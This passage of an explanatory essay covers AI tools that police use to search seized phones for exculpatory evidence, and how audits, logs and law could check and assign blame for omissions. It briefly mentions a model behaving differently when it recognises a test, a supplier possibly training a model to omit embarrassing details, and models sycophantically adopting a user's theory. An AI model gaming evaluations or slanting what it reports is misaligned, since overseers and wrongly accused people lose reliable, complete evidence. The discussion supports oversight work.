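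The most restrictive option is to ban AI from deciding what is exculpatory. Wallace would let prosecutors use AI to organise evidence, find duplicates and group similar items, but not to determine what counts as *Brady* material or to filter evidence in a way that obscures exculpatory items. This protects the principle that a lawyer makes the legal decision, and it would stop an office from assuming that items the AI did not flag need not be disclosed.

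In practice, organising material is hard to separate from deciding what matters, because an officer who reads only the top of a ranked list never judges the rest. A complete ban on ranking would leave her with keywords and guesswork. Under a narrower rule, AI could add items to what people read and disclose, but a low score would never be a sufficient reason to refuse an item the defence has asked for. That would keep most of the software's benefit and leave contested decisions to people.

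### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The high-risk systems listed in its Annex III include those that law enforcement agencies use to evaluate the reliability of evidence or to profile people during an investigation or prosecution. The annex also lists AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and in some countries those authorities might include prosecutors.

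The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses with a deferred start. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an explanation by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

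From then on, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks to fundamental rights, use suitable data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. Public bodies will generally have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

These rules would support several of the steps for the assault case, especially the log, but they don't require anyone to look for evidence of innocence. The Act ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose, so a tool sold to find threats could be accurate without finding a single friendly message. The rules also may not cover every search tool. Ranking messages by relevance may not count as evaluating their reliability, and the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile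 people. A supplier could argue that its ranking only prepares the officer's work, even though the ranking largely determines what she reads.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers more countries but is less specific. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign. States bound by it must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, assess its risks and provide remedies for violations. When AI significantly affects someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to challenge decisions based substantially on it. A suspect could use this to ask how the police searched the phone. Each state decides how to meet these obligations, so a requirement to search for the 12 messages would still have to come from national law.

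## How would compliance be checked?

When an AI investigator leaves out a message, its report looks the same as a report on a phone that never held that message. The only way to discover the omission is to read material the first search passed over. Liam Allan's lawyers could do this because the prosecution finally gave them the copy of the phone. Nobody knows how many similar failures have gone unnoticed. A police force that relies on complaints, appeals and collapsed trials to reveal omissions will count only those other people have found.

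### Reading the discarded pile

An auditor can look for relevant messages the software missed by reading some of those it didn't flag. Checking the flagged ones more carefully is no substitute. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that judgments about the items a search has selected put no useful limit on how many relevant items it missed. In the assault case, an officer could read all 1,200 or so flagged messages and still not know how many of the other 58,800 were relevant.

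If the software has 90 percent recall, about one of the 12 helpful messages remains among those 58,800 messages. An auditor who reads 1,000 of them at random will spend nearly three hours and have about a 2 percent chance of finding it (1,000 ÷ 58,800). A clean sample therefore proves little, because even if the software had missed all 12, the sample would contain none of them about 81 percent of the time.

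Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also showed that no sampling method avoids this. The number of messages the auditor must read is roughly proportional to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses she wants to rule out. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than 12 helpful messages remain, she would have to read about 13,000 and find no helpful ones, which would take 36 hours. To be equally sure that none remains, she would have to read 95 percent of the pile.

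Estimating recall directly is harder still. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a random sample may need to contain roughly 385 relevant documents, which means reading about 38,500 documents if one in 100 is relevant. Only one message in 5,000 on the complainant's phone helps the suspect, so the auditor would need to read almost two million messages, but the phone holds only 60,000.

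Sampling works better across many cases. Suppose a force reads 1,000 unflagged messages from each of 300 similar phones. It can expect to find about five helpful messages if the software misses one on each phone, and about 60 if it misses all 12. That difference is enough to tell a good tool from a bad one, and the reading would take one officer about half a year. But it would rarely help an individual suspect, and the officer would read 300,000 private messages that nobody otherwise had a reason to open.

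Checking whether the software processed the material at all would intrude less. If an auditor picks 50 voice messages and finds that the software transcribed none of them, she has found a serious fault without listening to any.

An audit also needs someone to decide which messages are helpful, and people disagree. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test of an AI review tool on 45,004 documents from the American opioid industry. An expert read a random 1,000 of them and judged 73 relevant. By her standard, the tool found 87.7 percent of the relevant documents, though with so few in the sample the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 78 to 94 percent. The contract lawyers who reviewed the same collection had rejected 34 percent of the documents she considered relevant, and she rejected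 61 percent of those they had accepted.

People could disagree at least as much about whether a friendly text message helps a man accused of assault. A police audit could have two people, one of them a defence lawyer, judge each item, and could report how often they disagreed.

Buyers should also be careful with statistics that sound precise. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that a "margin of error of ±2% at a 95% confidence level" usually means only that someone drew a random sample of 2,400. Two percent of 58,800 messages is nearly 1,200, about a hundred times the number that matter here. The same paper objects to validating only the AI tool and not keyword searches or human reading. If police forces had to audit software but not an officer who reads 300 messages about violence, they would have a reason to keep the worse method.

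### Tests with planted messages

In a seeded test, auditors plant known exculpatory items in a case and count how many the AI investigator finds and reports. They can plant as many as they need, so they don't have to search for rare real ones. If the investigator finds and reports all 100 planted items, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate is about 3 percent, because an investigator that missed 3 percent of such items would have about a 5 percent chance of catching 100 in a row (0.97 to the power 100).

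To show that the software's miss rate is below 1 percent, a test needs about 300 items if the software misses none, or about 470 if it misses one. A suspect who needs all 12 messages needs a tool with recall of about 99 percent, and a test with 100 items is too small to show this.

These figures assume that the planted items resemble real ones. A test using three hundred friendly texts in standard English would not show how well the AI investigator handles voice messages, slang or a friend who refers to the suspect by a nickname. The person who writes the test also knows what the defence is, and may make the messages too obvious.

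Auditors could instead take items from old cases in which the defence or an appeal court found what the police had missed. They would have to change the names and details, since a model's training data may include accounts of famous cases. Some items should matter only when combined with another part of the file, such as a text about hockey practice that explains a bruise. The auditors should also count false alarms, or a tool could pass by flagging everything. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so test cases should look as much like ordinary police work as possible.

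One test run isn't enough to check a tool. *Scout* (2025), a paper on a tool that picks out seized files for investigators to examine first, gives no accuracy figures for complete datasets, because such models' output varies between runs and a run may skip some findings. By repeating the test, a police force would learn whether its tool misses different items each time, in which case extra runs help, or always misses the same ones.

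A supplier could also tune its product to the test. The guarantees in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's paper hold only if the search method is fixed before anyone looks at the audit results. A supplier that updates the underlying model, or adjusts its software after seeing which items the software missed, should therefore be tested on new items.

Auditors must work on a copy of a closed case, because a fake message in a live file could end up in court. They can still test officers with the copy. If the software flags all 100 items and only 60 reach the prosecutor's list, the other 40 were lost after the software flagged them, so better software won't solve the problem.

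### Swapping the roles

Suppose two men fight outside a bar and each says the other struck first. An auditor could run the software twice on the same file, changing only which man the file names as the suspect. The timeline and the list of witnesses worth interviewing should stay the same. If the software describes a bystander as reliable when she supports the complainant but doubtful when she supports the suspect, the label is affecting its assessment.

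The assault case is less symmetrical. "I had a lovely time" helps the suspect because the complainant wrote it, and would mean much less if he were accusing her. The auditor could instead reverse the instruction, so that one run looks for evidence that supports the complainant's account and the other for evidence that supports the suspect's. Both runs would also produce a neutral timeline, and the two timelines should match. If a message appears only in the timeline from the suspect's run, an ordinary police request might have missed it.

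Differences are likely, since some recent models readily adopt a theory the user suggests. But output varies even when the instruction stays the same, so the auditor should first run the same instruction several times. If identical requests produce lists that overlap by 95 percent and reversed requests produce lists that overlap by 70 percent, reversing the instruction probably explains most of the difference between the lists.

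Role swaps are easy to run because they work on any closed case, without anyone having to know the right answer. But they can't detect a message that the software misses under both instructions. A tool that ignored every voice message would treat the two sides identically, but it would not be objective, just as neglecting both sides equally was not objective at the International Criminal Court.

### Logs, prompts and drafts

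A log is the easiest way to catch a one-sided instruction. If an officer typed "find threats and mentions of injury" and nothing else, a supervisor could see that in less than a minute. Besides the searches, the log should keep the ranking and every draft of the report. It can identify messages by number, so that it doesn't become another copy of the complainant's private messages.

Drafts matter because software can change evidence while tidying it. Calder and colleagues point out that officers who attended the same incident often write similar statements, and that a language model could make them nearly identical. A defence lawyer might then suggest that the officers had colluded. A model's safeguards might also remove offensive language from a witness's account. In either case, a court could compare the final statement with what the officer or witness originally said.

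The police must not be able to rewrite the log later. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the codes that follow. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the police should send the latest code to a court or another outside body each day. That copy would serve the same purpose as the printout that preserved the real date on the Osaka disk.

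California requires some of these records, but only for police reports written with AI. Senate Bill 524 passed on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524*, and has applied since the start of 2026. Under the law, as given in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, a report written wholly or partly with AI must say so and name the program. The agency must keep the first AI draft, and a record of who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from, for as long as it keeps the final report. The officer must sign a statement that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.

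An officer could honestly sign that statement on a report that leaves out all 12 messages, because the statement covers truth, not completeness. The law also applies only to software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it doesn't cover a tool that searches phones. It doesn't mention prompts or cover later drafts, although an early version of the bill, posted on the legislation tracker LegiPlex, would have made agencies keep every draft.

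Even this modest rule conflicted with the leading product, Axon's Draft One. When the governor signed the bill, EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported that Draft One was designed not to keep a record of who wrote which part. Police departments would have to save the drafts themselves, get Axon to change the product or stop using it. A force that wants logs should therefore ask for them before buying a product.

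The supplier may not be the best keeper of those logs. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that companies selling several kinds of police technology have an interest in how AI-assisted police reports describe their products. They could train a model to leave out an embarrassing detail about another of their devices. Stanley bases this concern on the companies' incentives and doesn't claim that any company has been caught doing it. The risk is still a good reason to store the logs and run the tests somewhere the supplier doesn't control.

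### What the defence may know about the tool

A log protects a suspect only if somebody with a reason to question it can read it. In England and Wales, the natural place for its contents is the disclosure management document, where the defence and the judge can read how the police have searched.

Fisher's recommendation 23, which the Home Office response reproduces, would require prosecutors to give the defence this document at least seven days before the first main hearing in the Crown Court. Recommendation 24 would add details of the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality to the document. A relevant officer would also have to certify that the police had configured the tool correctly and used it competently.

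The government supported sharing the document early but preferred a pilot in CPS cases to committing to the seven-day deadline. It said wider court reforms might move the hearing and a rigid deadline could lead to worse documents. It accepted recommendation 24 in principle but rejected certification by an individual officer, after police and prosecutors raised concerns. It wants information about technology to refer to "organisational wide assurance processes" instead.

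Eddison-Cook says this leaves open what the defence can ask for, and from whom, if it suspects that the AI missed something. Assurance from the whole organisation can show a court that the tool passed its tests, but not what an officer typed on a particular afternoon. A personal certificate wouldn't help much either. Disclosure officers already sign one about the material they reveal, and an officer who wrongly believes he read the whole phone will sign another. Attaching the search instructions and settings to the document would be more useful than the assurance or the certificate.

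The seven-day rule would also leave out cases in which prosecutors expect a guilty plea and cases charged under the lower standard for urgent charges. Many of the rape and sexual assault cases that prosecutors stopped in early 2018 had been charged under that lower standard.

Fisher's intensive disclosure regime, which the government may pilot, would go further. Prosecutors would give the court full details of how they had configured their software, and a judge would decide how the defence would get information about the tool, and possibly access to it. A suspect with one disputed phone would probably not qualify, though his lawyer may need the help more than a large company's lawyer does.

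Access to the material matters more to the defence than access to the tool. A suspect knows which friend was at the bar, what nickname people used for him and which conversation looks incomplete, as Danny Kay did. Open-file discovery lets the defence make full use of that knowledge. Leveson's proposal to let the defence suggest searches would allow it to use much of that knowledge without exposing the complainant's whole phone, especially if the defence could also write instructions for the police's software.

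Lawyers also need to be paid to do this early, before other evidence disappears. A legal aid payment for work before charge has existed since 2021, but the Home Office acknowledges in its response that few lawyers have claimed it.

### Trade secrets and independent experts

In a criminal case, an officer's instructions to an AI tool describe how the state investigated someone, so a supplier has no good claim to keep them secret, though it may say that its methods are confidential. The law firm in Cormack and Grossman's study let outsiders reanalyse its data but kept its instructions secret, so nobody else could examine whether different wording would have changed the result. Seeded tests and role swaps don't require anyone to see the supplier's code. The tester only needs to be able to run the program, which a purchase contract can guarantee.

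Eddison-Cook sets out three ways to bring in technical expertise. A statutory regulator would be independent, but slow to set up and prone to box-ticking. An expert shared by both sides could explain to a court how the police used the tool in one case, but would be expensive and couldn't handle the volume of cases. Private companies could start soonest, though some of them also sell review tools to the agencies they would be checking.

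A regulator is best placed to run seeded tests, because one set of several hundred good test items could serve every police force that uses the same product. The government's plan to buy police technology nationally would make this testing cheaper. A shared expert makes more sense for the few trials in which the search itself is disputed.

### Investigating the case again

None of these checks would have revealed that nobody had tested the Ohkawara dryers. Somebody has to investigate a case again to find lines of inquiry outside the evidence already collected. A second team would start afresh, without seeing the first team's conclusions. An inspectorate should choose the cases for reinvestigation at random and include guilty pleas, which judges rarely examine closely.

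This check is the most thorough and takes the most work. Reading the complainant's phone in full takes about 167 hours, so one officer could reread only about ten such phones a year. If she found no serious omission in any of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The second team may also arrive too late to recover a bar's camera footage or a witness's memory, and it would have to intrude on the complainant again, perhaps after the case had ended. A national inspectorate could manage a few dozen cases a year and use them to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

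Courts will find some of the remaining failures. Fisher also recommended that when the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction over disclosure, the prosecuting authority should find out why and consider whether the same failing affected other convictions. The government agreed. If the failing was a faulty software setting, a force that had kept its logs could quickly search for every case that used it.

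### Which checks for which failure

| Failure | Checks most likely to catch it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The officer searches only for threats | Instruction log, read by the defence or a supervisor | Cases where nobody reads the log |
| The software skips a type of material, such as voice messages | Varied seeded tests and a check of what it processed | Types that the testers didn't think of |
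| The software adopts the officer's theory | Role swaps and reversed instructions | Mistakes that stay the same in both runs |
| The software flags a message but the report buries it | Seeded tests that follow items into the final report, plus saved drafts | Careless reading in live cases |
| Someone alters or deletes a record | Tamper-evident log with a code held outside the police | Anything that never entered the log |
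| Nobody collected the evidence | Defence requests and independent re-investigation | Evidence that has already disappeared |

A police force could afford to keep the log in every case, and to run seeded tests and role swaps before it buys a tool and after each update. Together, these checks would catch the one-sided search in Liam Allan's case and most faults that affect many suspects at once. They would help much less when a search of one suspect's phone goes wrong in an unusual way. If a well-tested tool misses one oddly worded message among 58,800, a random sample will almost certainly miss it too. The suspect's best chance is to remember something about the conversation and have his lawyer get the phone searched again.

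## Who answers when an AI investigator leaves out exculpatory evidence?

In June 2026 Derbyshire Police said it was investigating one of its officers on suspicion of perverting the course of justice, over the alleged use of AI to create evidential material in several cases. The force's statement, quoted in Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026), did not name the officer or describe the material. Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence in rape cases*, citing unnamed sources, reported that a detective had allegedly used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, telling it to give the statements as much impact as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. Some rape convictions are under review. Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer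 Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026) reported that the allegations were still under investigation in late October. No court has ruled on them.

News of the investigation broke in the week that PoliceAI opened, according to Vibe 107.6's *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to create evidence*. Alex Murray, who runs the new centre, had already told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements because of doubts about its reliability. At that point he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of misuse of AI.

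A second Derbyshire inquiry became public in October. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the police watchdog, the IOPC, was investigating a senior detective for possible gross misconduct. The detective allegedly entered sensitive case information into Copilot and used it to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. The IOPC has made no finding. The detective seems to be a different officer from the one in the first inquiry. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* reports this and gives the rank as detective chief inspector, but it is weak evidence on its own because it is an unsigned summary.

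Both inquiries concern a person who allegedly steered a tool. If a detective told a chatbot to slant a case summary, the detective is to blame, and the saved prompts may prove it. Blame is harder to assign when software leaves something out without being told to.

### One missed message

Suppose a court convicts the man in the assault case. The police had used software that passed its tests, and the officer had asked it for evidence on both sides. It processed all 60,000 messages and flagged 11 of the 12 that helped the defendant. It gave a low score to the twelfth, in which the complainant told a friend that nothing had happened that evening. The officer read all the flagged messages but no others. Two years later, the friend finds the twelfth message on her phone.

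The man wants the court to overturn his conviction and the state to compensate him, and he may want to see somebody punished. In most legal systems, each of these depends on its own rules, so he can get one without the others.

### Does the prosecution know what its software has processed?

In the United States, the defendant would rely on *Brady*, which applies even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. The state would probably reply that nobody knew about the message. The software had converted it into a score, but no officer or prosecutor had read it.

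Courts in other fields have had to decide what a program's operator knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Whether the sales were binding depended partly on whether the seller knew the buyers were making a mistake. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program did only what he had written it to do. That approach would not help the man in the assault case, because neither the officer who wrote the search instruction nor the engineers who built the tool knew about the message.

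He has a better argument that doesn't require anyone to decide what software knows. In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the Supreme Court said that if a prosecutor's file contains evidence highly probative of innocence, she should be "presumed to recognize its significance" even if she overlooked it. *Kyles* extended her responsibility to evidence known to the police. The two cases suggest that the message counts because the police had it on their server, whatever the software did with it. But a court could decide that an unread message in a copied phone is not yet known to anyone, and so falls outside *Kyles*.

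Courts would be wrong to accept that reply, because doing so would reward police forces for reading less. The man's case is even stronger if the software had flagged the message and the officer stopped reading before she reached it, because the log would show that the police had a specific warning.

The state could avoid the problem by handing over the whole phone. When the US government prosecuted Jeffrey Skilling, the former head of Enron, it gave the defence several hundred million pages in a searchable database. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that the government had not suppressed the helpful documents among them, partly because it had also supplied indexes and a set of important documents. But few courts would want the police to give a complainant's entire phone to the man she has accused.

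If the court accepts that the state suppressed the message and that the message would probably have changed the result, he gets a new trial. Compensation is much harder to get. The Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that an official's negligence alone does not violate due process, so an honest oversight can undo a conviction under *Brady* without supporting a damages claim. Prosecutors have immunity for their work as advocates, and after *Connick* he could win a suit against the city only by showing something like deliberate indifference. Most states have laws that compensate wrongly convicted people without proof of fault, but these laws usually require proof of innocence.

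*Connick* also gives cities a reason not to test their software. If a test shows that the software misses messages to friends and the city keeps using it, a jury could find the city indifferent to a known problem. A city's lawyers might prefer to have no such test result on file, which is a good reason for legislatures to require testing.

### Germany pays without finding a culprit

A German court can reopen a case because of new facts or evidence that could lead to an acquittal. Evidence is new if the judges didn't consider it when they reached their verdict, even if the authorities had it all along. The man would not have to show what the police or the prosecutor knew, or what information the software had, so the main difficulty in the American case hardly arises.

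After an acquittal, the defendant would normally receive a fixed sum for each day he spent in prison, plus compensation for financial losses he can prove. A 1971 law provides for these payments whether or not anyone was at fault. The daily sum is small, but he doesn't have to sue an official to get it.

He could claim more under the rules on state liability, which combine section 839 of the Civil Code with Article 34 of the constitution. The state has to pay if an official breached a duty owed to him, intentionally or through negligence, and it can recover the money from the official only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Courts ask only whether a prosecutor's decision to charge was defensible, and a prosecutor who relied on a tested search would probably meet that standard. But a claimant doesn't have to identify the official who made the mistake, so he could also argue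 that the authority was negligent in buying the tool or supervising its use.

Punishment is almost impossible because the German offences of perverting justice and prosecuting an innocent person both require intent. The wrongly convicted man could leave prison with his conviction quashed and some compensation without anyone even being reprimanded, and in this example that may be the right result.

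### England and Wales can free him and pay nothing

The Court of Appeal must quash a conviction it considers unsafe. It doesn't have to find that anyone behaved badly, as Danny Kay's case shows. The message that nothing had happened would give the man a strong appeal if the judges accepted that it was genuine and that a jury might have believed it.

If the message had surfaced before the verdict, his lawyers could have asked the judge to stay the case for abuse of process. English judges stay cases when a fair trial has become impossible, or when trying the defendant at all would offend the court's sense of justice, but not to punish the police. An unintentional software error would rarely meet either test, since the judge could adjourn the trial and let the defence use the message. A stay would be more likely if the delay had deprived the defence of other evidence, for example because the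 friend had died and nobody could recover her replies.

English law is harshest on compensation. Since 2014, a person whose conviction was quashed has had to show that a new fact proves beyond reasonable doubt that he did not commit the offence. One message to a friend could easily make a conviction unsafe without proving innocence to that standard. He could try to sue, but English courts have held that the CPS owes no general duty of care to the people it prosecutes, and a claim for malicious prosecution requires malice.

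The police officer is unlikely to be disciplined either. Disciplinary proceedings are for breaches serious enough to justify a formal sanction, and an officer who followed the approved procedure has probably not committed one. Even serious allegations may not be investigated independently. According to the *Independent review of the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, the watchdog investigated one in six of the matters referred to it in 2018/19 and expected to investigate one in 28 in 2023/24. Forces deal with most of the rest themselves. In response to an information request, Dorset Police reported no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI from January 2023 to May 2026. Its staff may have behaved well, or nobody may have checked, and the figure wouldn't include cases where an officer used a tool properly but it missed a message.

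### Punishing someone doesn't free anyone

The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) reports that at least 64 serving or former police officers in the UK went to prison between 2023 and 2026. The authorities have no legal duty to review the convictions those officers helped to secure, and no central system records whether anyone has done so.

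The proposed remedy is named after Winston Trew, who was convicted on the evidence of a corrupt detective, Derek Ridgewell. Ridgewell went to prison, but the British Transport Police did not review his cases at the time, a failure it has since called "simply inexcusable". Trew cleared his name in 2019, after nearly 50 years. Since 2018 the Court of Appeal has overturned the convictions of 13 people in cases linked to Ridgewell.

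The researchers want the police and the CPS to identify every finished case in which an imprisoned officer played a material part, including by handling disclosure, and to notify those affected if their convictions may be unsafe. A similar duty would suit software even better, because a force's logs would list every case in which a faulty search tool was used. That duty should apply even if no one goes to prison, since a software fault may never lead to a prosecution.

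### The officer, the prosecutor and the force

An officer controls the instruction she types and how much she reads. If she searched only for threats, or ignored a flagged message, she should answer for it. In the example she did neither, so blaming her would make her what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controls.

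Official guidance makes this more likely. The College of Policing says relevant staff should be able to access, assess and understand an AI system's reasoning, reliability and fairness. Thorne, a computing lecturer, points out that asking a generative model how it reached an answer may not help, because its explanation may also be generated text rather than a record of what happened. An officer can check a sentence in a summary against the original evidence, but she has no comparable way to understand why one message among 58,800 got a low score.

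A force's own rules can also expose her to blame. TechSpot reports that Derbyshire approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. It is hard to think of a useful summary of a criminal case that contains none of these. If the allegations against the senior detective are true, the misconduct is far more serious than misunderstanding an unclear rule. But a force that approves a tool for summaries but forbids the material most worth summarising should expect some officers to break the rule, and it shares the responsibility when they do.

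The prosecutor is less directly involved in the search. She should ask how the police searched the phone and return any one-sided search instruction to them, and she is at fault if she doesn't. If the log shows a balanced search by a tested tool, she has little more to ask unless the defence suggests something specific.

That leaves the force, which chose the software, set the threshold below which nobody reads the messages, and decided how much testing to pay for. An AI error can help end its chief's career. Police Professional reports that Copilot's invented references to crowd trouble contributed to chief constable Craig Guildford's decision to retire early in January 2026. West Midlands Police had used those references to justify a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans. The mistake came to light because Copilot had described disorder at a match that never took place, and anyone could check whether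 the match had happened. When an AI leaves out a message, journalists and politicians have nothing to check, so a chief constable is much less likely to resign over it.

### What Horizon showed about blaming a computer

The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when prosecutors trust a supplier's software. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. When the system showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. By 2015, British courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself had brought most of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

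English law made the accusations harder to resist. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that computers worked unless the defence produced some evidence that they didn't. A sub-postmaster could rarely do so, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence for it without disclosing bugs he knew about.

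In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption. It focused on software-generated evidence and suggested that the change not cover routine items such as text messages and reports extracted from phones. Such a reform might not help the man in the assault case. The court would have no reason to doubt that the 11 messages were copied correctly, and nobody would offer the software's low score for the twelfth as evidence. The danger is that the court will place a similar, looser trust in the search, and assume it was complete when an officer testifies that it found nothing else relevant. Judges could prevent this by requiring anyone who relies on a search result to disclose the search's measured recall and the instructions used to run it.

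Horizon also shows that victims can get a remedy even when no one has been held to blame. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure were so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to the court's conscience. In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute, without waiting for individual appeals. At that time no court had convicted anyone for causing the scandal. The public was paying the compensation, and Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral but not a legal obligation to contribute.

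### Can he sue the supplier?

New European rules on defective products make it easier, in principle, to hold the manufacturer liable. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

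The main obstacle is that the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the claimant doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover loss of liberty, or the loss of a job or reputation by itself, so a man who left prison healthy could not use the directive, however long he had served. If prison left him with severe depression, he could have a claim, because personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. He could then also recover the financial losses that followed from his illness.

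He would also have to show that the tool was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and nobody can expect a search tool to find everything. If the supplier accurately stated that the tool finds 90 percent of relevant material, one miss is not obviously a defect. He would have a stronger case if the tool skipped every voice message without warning. The supplier couldn't reduce its liability to him merely because an officer's mistake contributed to the harm, but it would probably argue that the court's verdict, rather than the search, caused his imprisonment.

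The directive doesn't apply in England and Wales. Within the EU, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves other claims against suppliers mostly to national law. A police force is in a stronger position than a suspect because it can write the supplier's liability into the purchase contract. Suppliers promote accountability as a selling point. In TechRadar's *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization*, an executive at the investigation-software company Clue warns that AI may omit information vital to a case, and recommends specialist products that document every query and output. Buyers could ask such suppliers to accept liability for what their products omit.

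### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't predict everything they will do and their users can't fully control them, so it seems unfair to blame either, and the machine itself can't be held responsible. The missed message fits this description because the engineers didn't write a rule that hid it, the officer gave a fair instruction, and the force had tested the tool.

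A common reply is that the agency can always be made to answer. It chose to use the software, it benefits from the time saved, and it can pay compensation and change its methods even if none of its staff did anything wrong. This is convincing as far as the man's remedy is concerned. An appeal court can already quash his conviction without finding fault, and German law shows that a state can also pay compensation without fault. If he gets nothing, as might happen in England or the United States, it is because those countries have chosen to make compensation depend on fault or proof of innocence. The same rules would apply if a tired detective had overlooked his message.

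Even a single, identifiable institution can avoid answering for years. Sub-postmasters needed about two decades to make the Post Office answer, because it controlled the records that would have shown it was wrong. A police force that keeps no search log has the same advantage.

The reply is also less convincing about punishment. A fine on a police force comes out of public money and may not hurt anyone who made the decisions. Another philosopher, John Danaher, describes a "retribution gap", where people want to punish someone for a harm caused by a machine but find nobody who deserves it. He warned that they may then pick a scapegoat. In the assault case, the most likely scapegoat is the officer. But if everyone took proper care, the absence of a culprit isn't a failure of the law. Any method of searching 60,000 messages will sometimes miss a relevant one, and the man's claim to be freed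 and compensated doesn't depend on anyone deserving punishment.

A legislature could therefore require the state to pay whenever a court quashes a conviction because the police did not disclose exculpatory evidence they held, whether a person or a program missed it. Police leaders might object that this would give a force a financial reason to keep quiet about mistakes it discovered later. That risk is real, but paying from a national fund instead of the force's own budget could reduce it.
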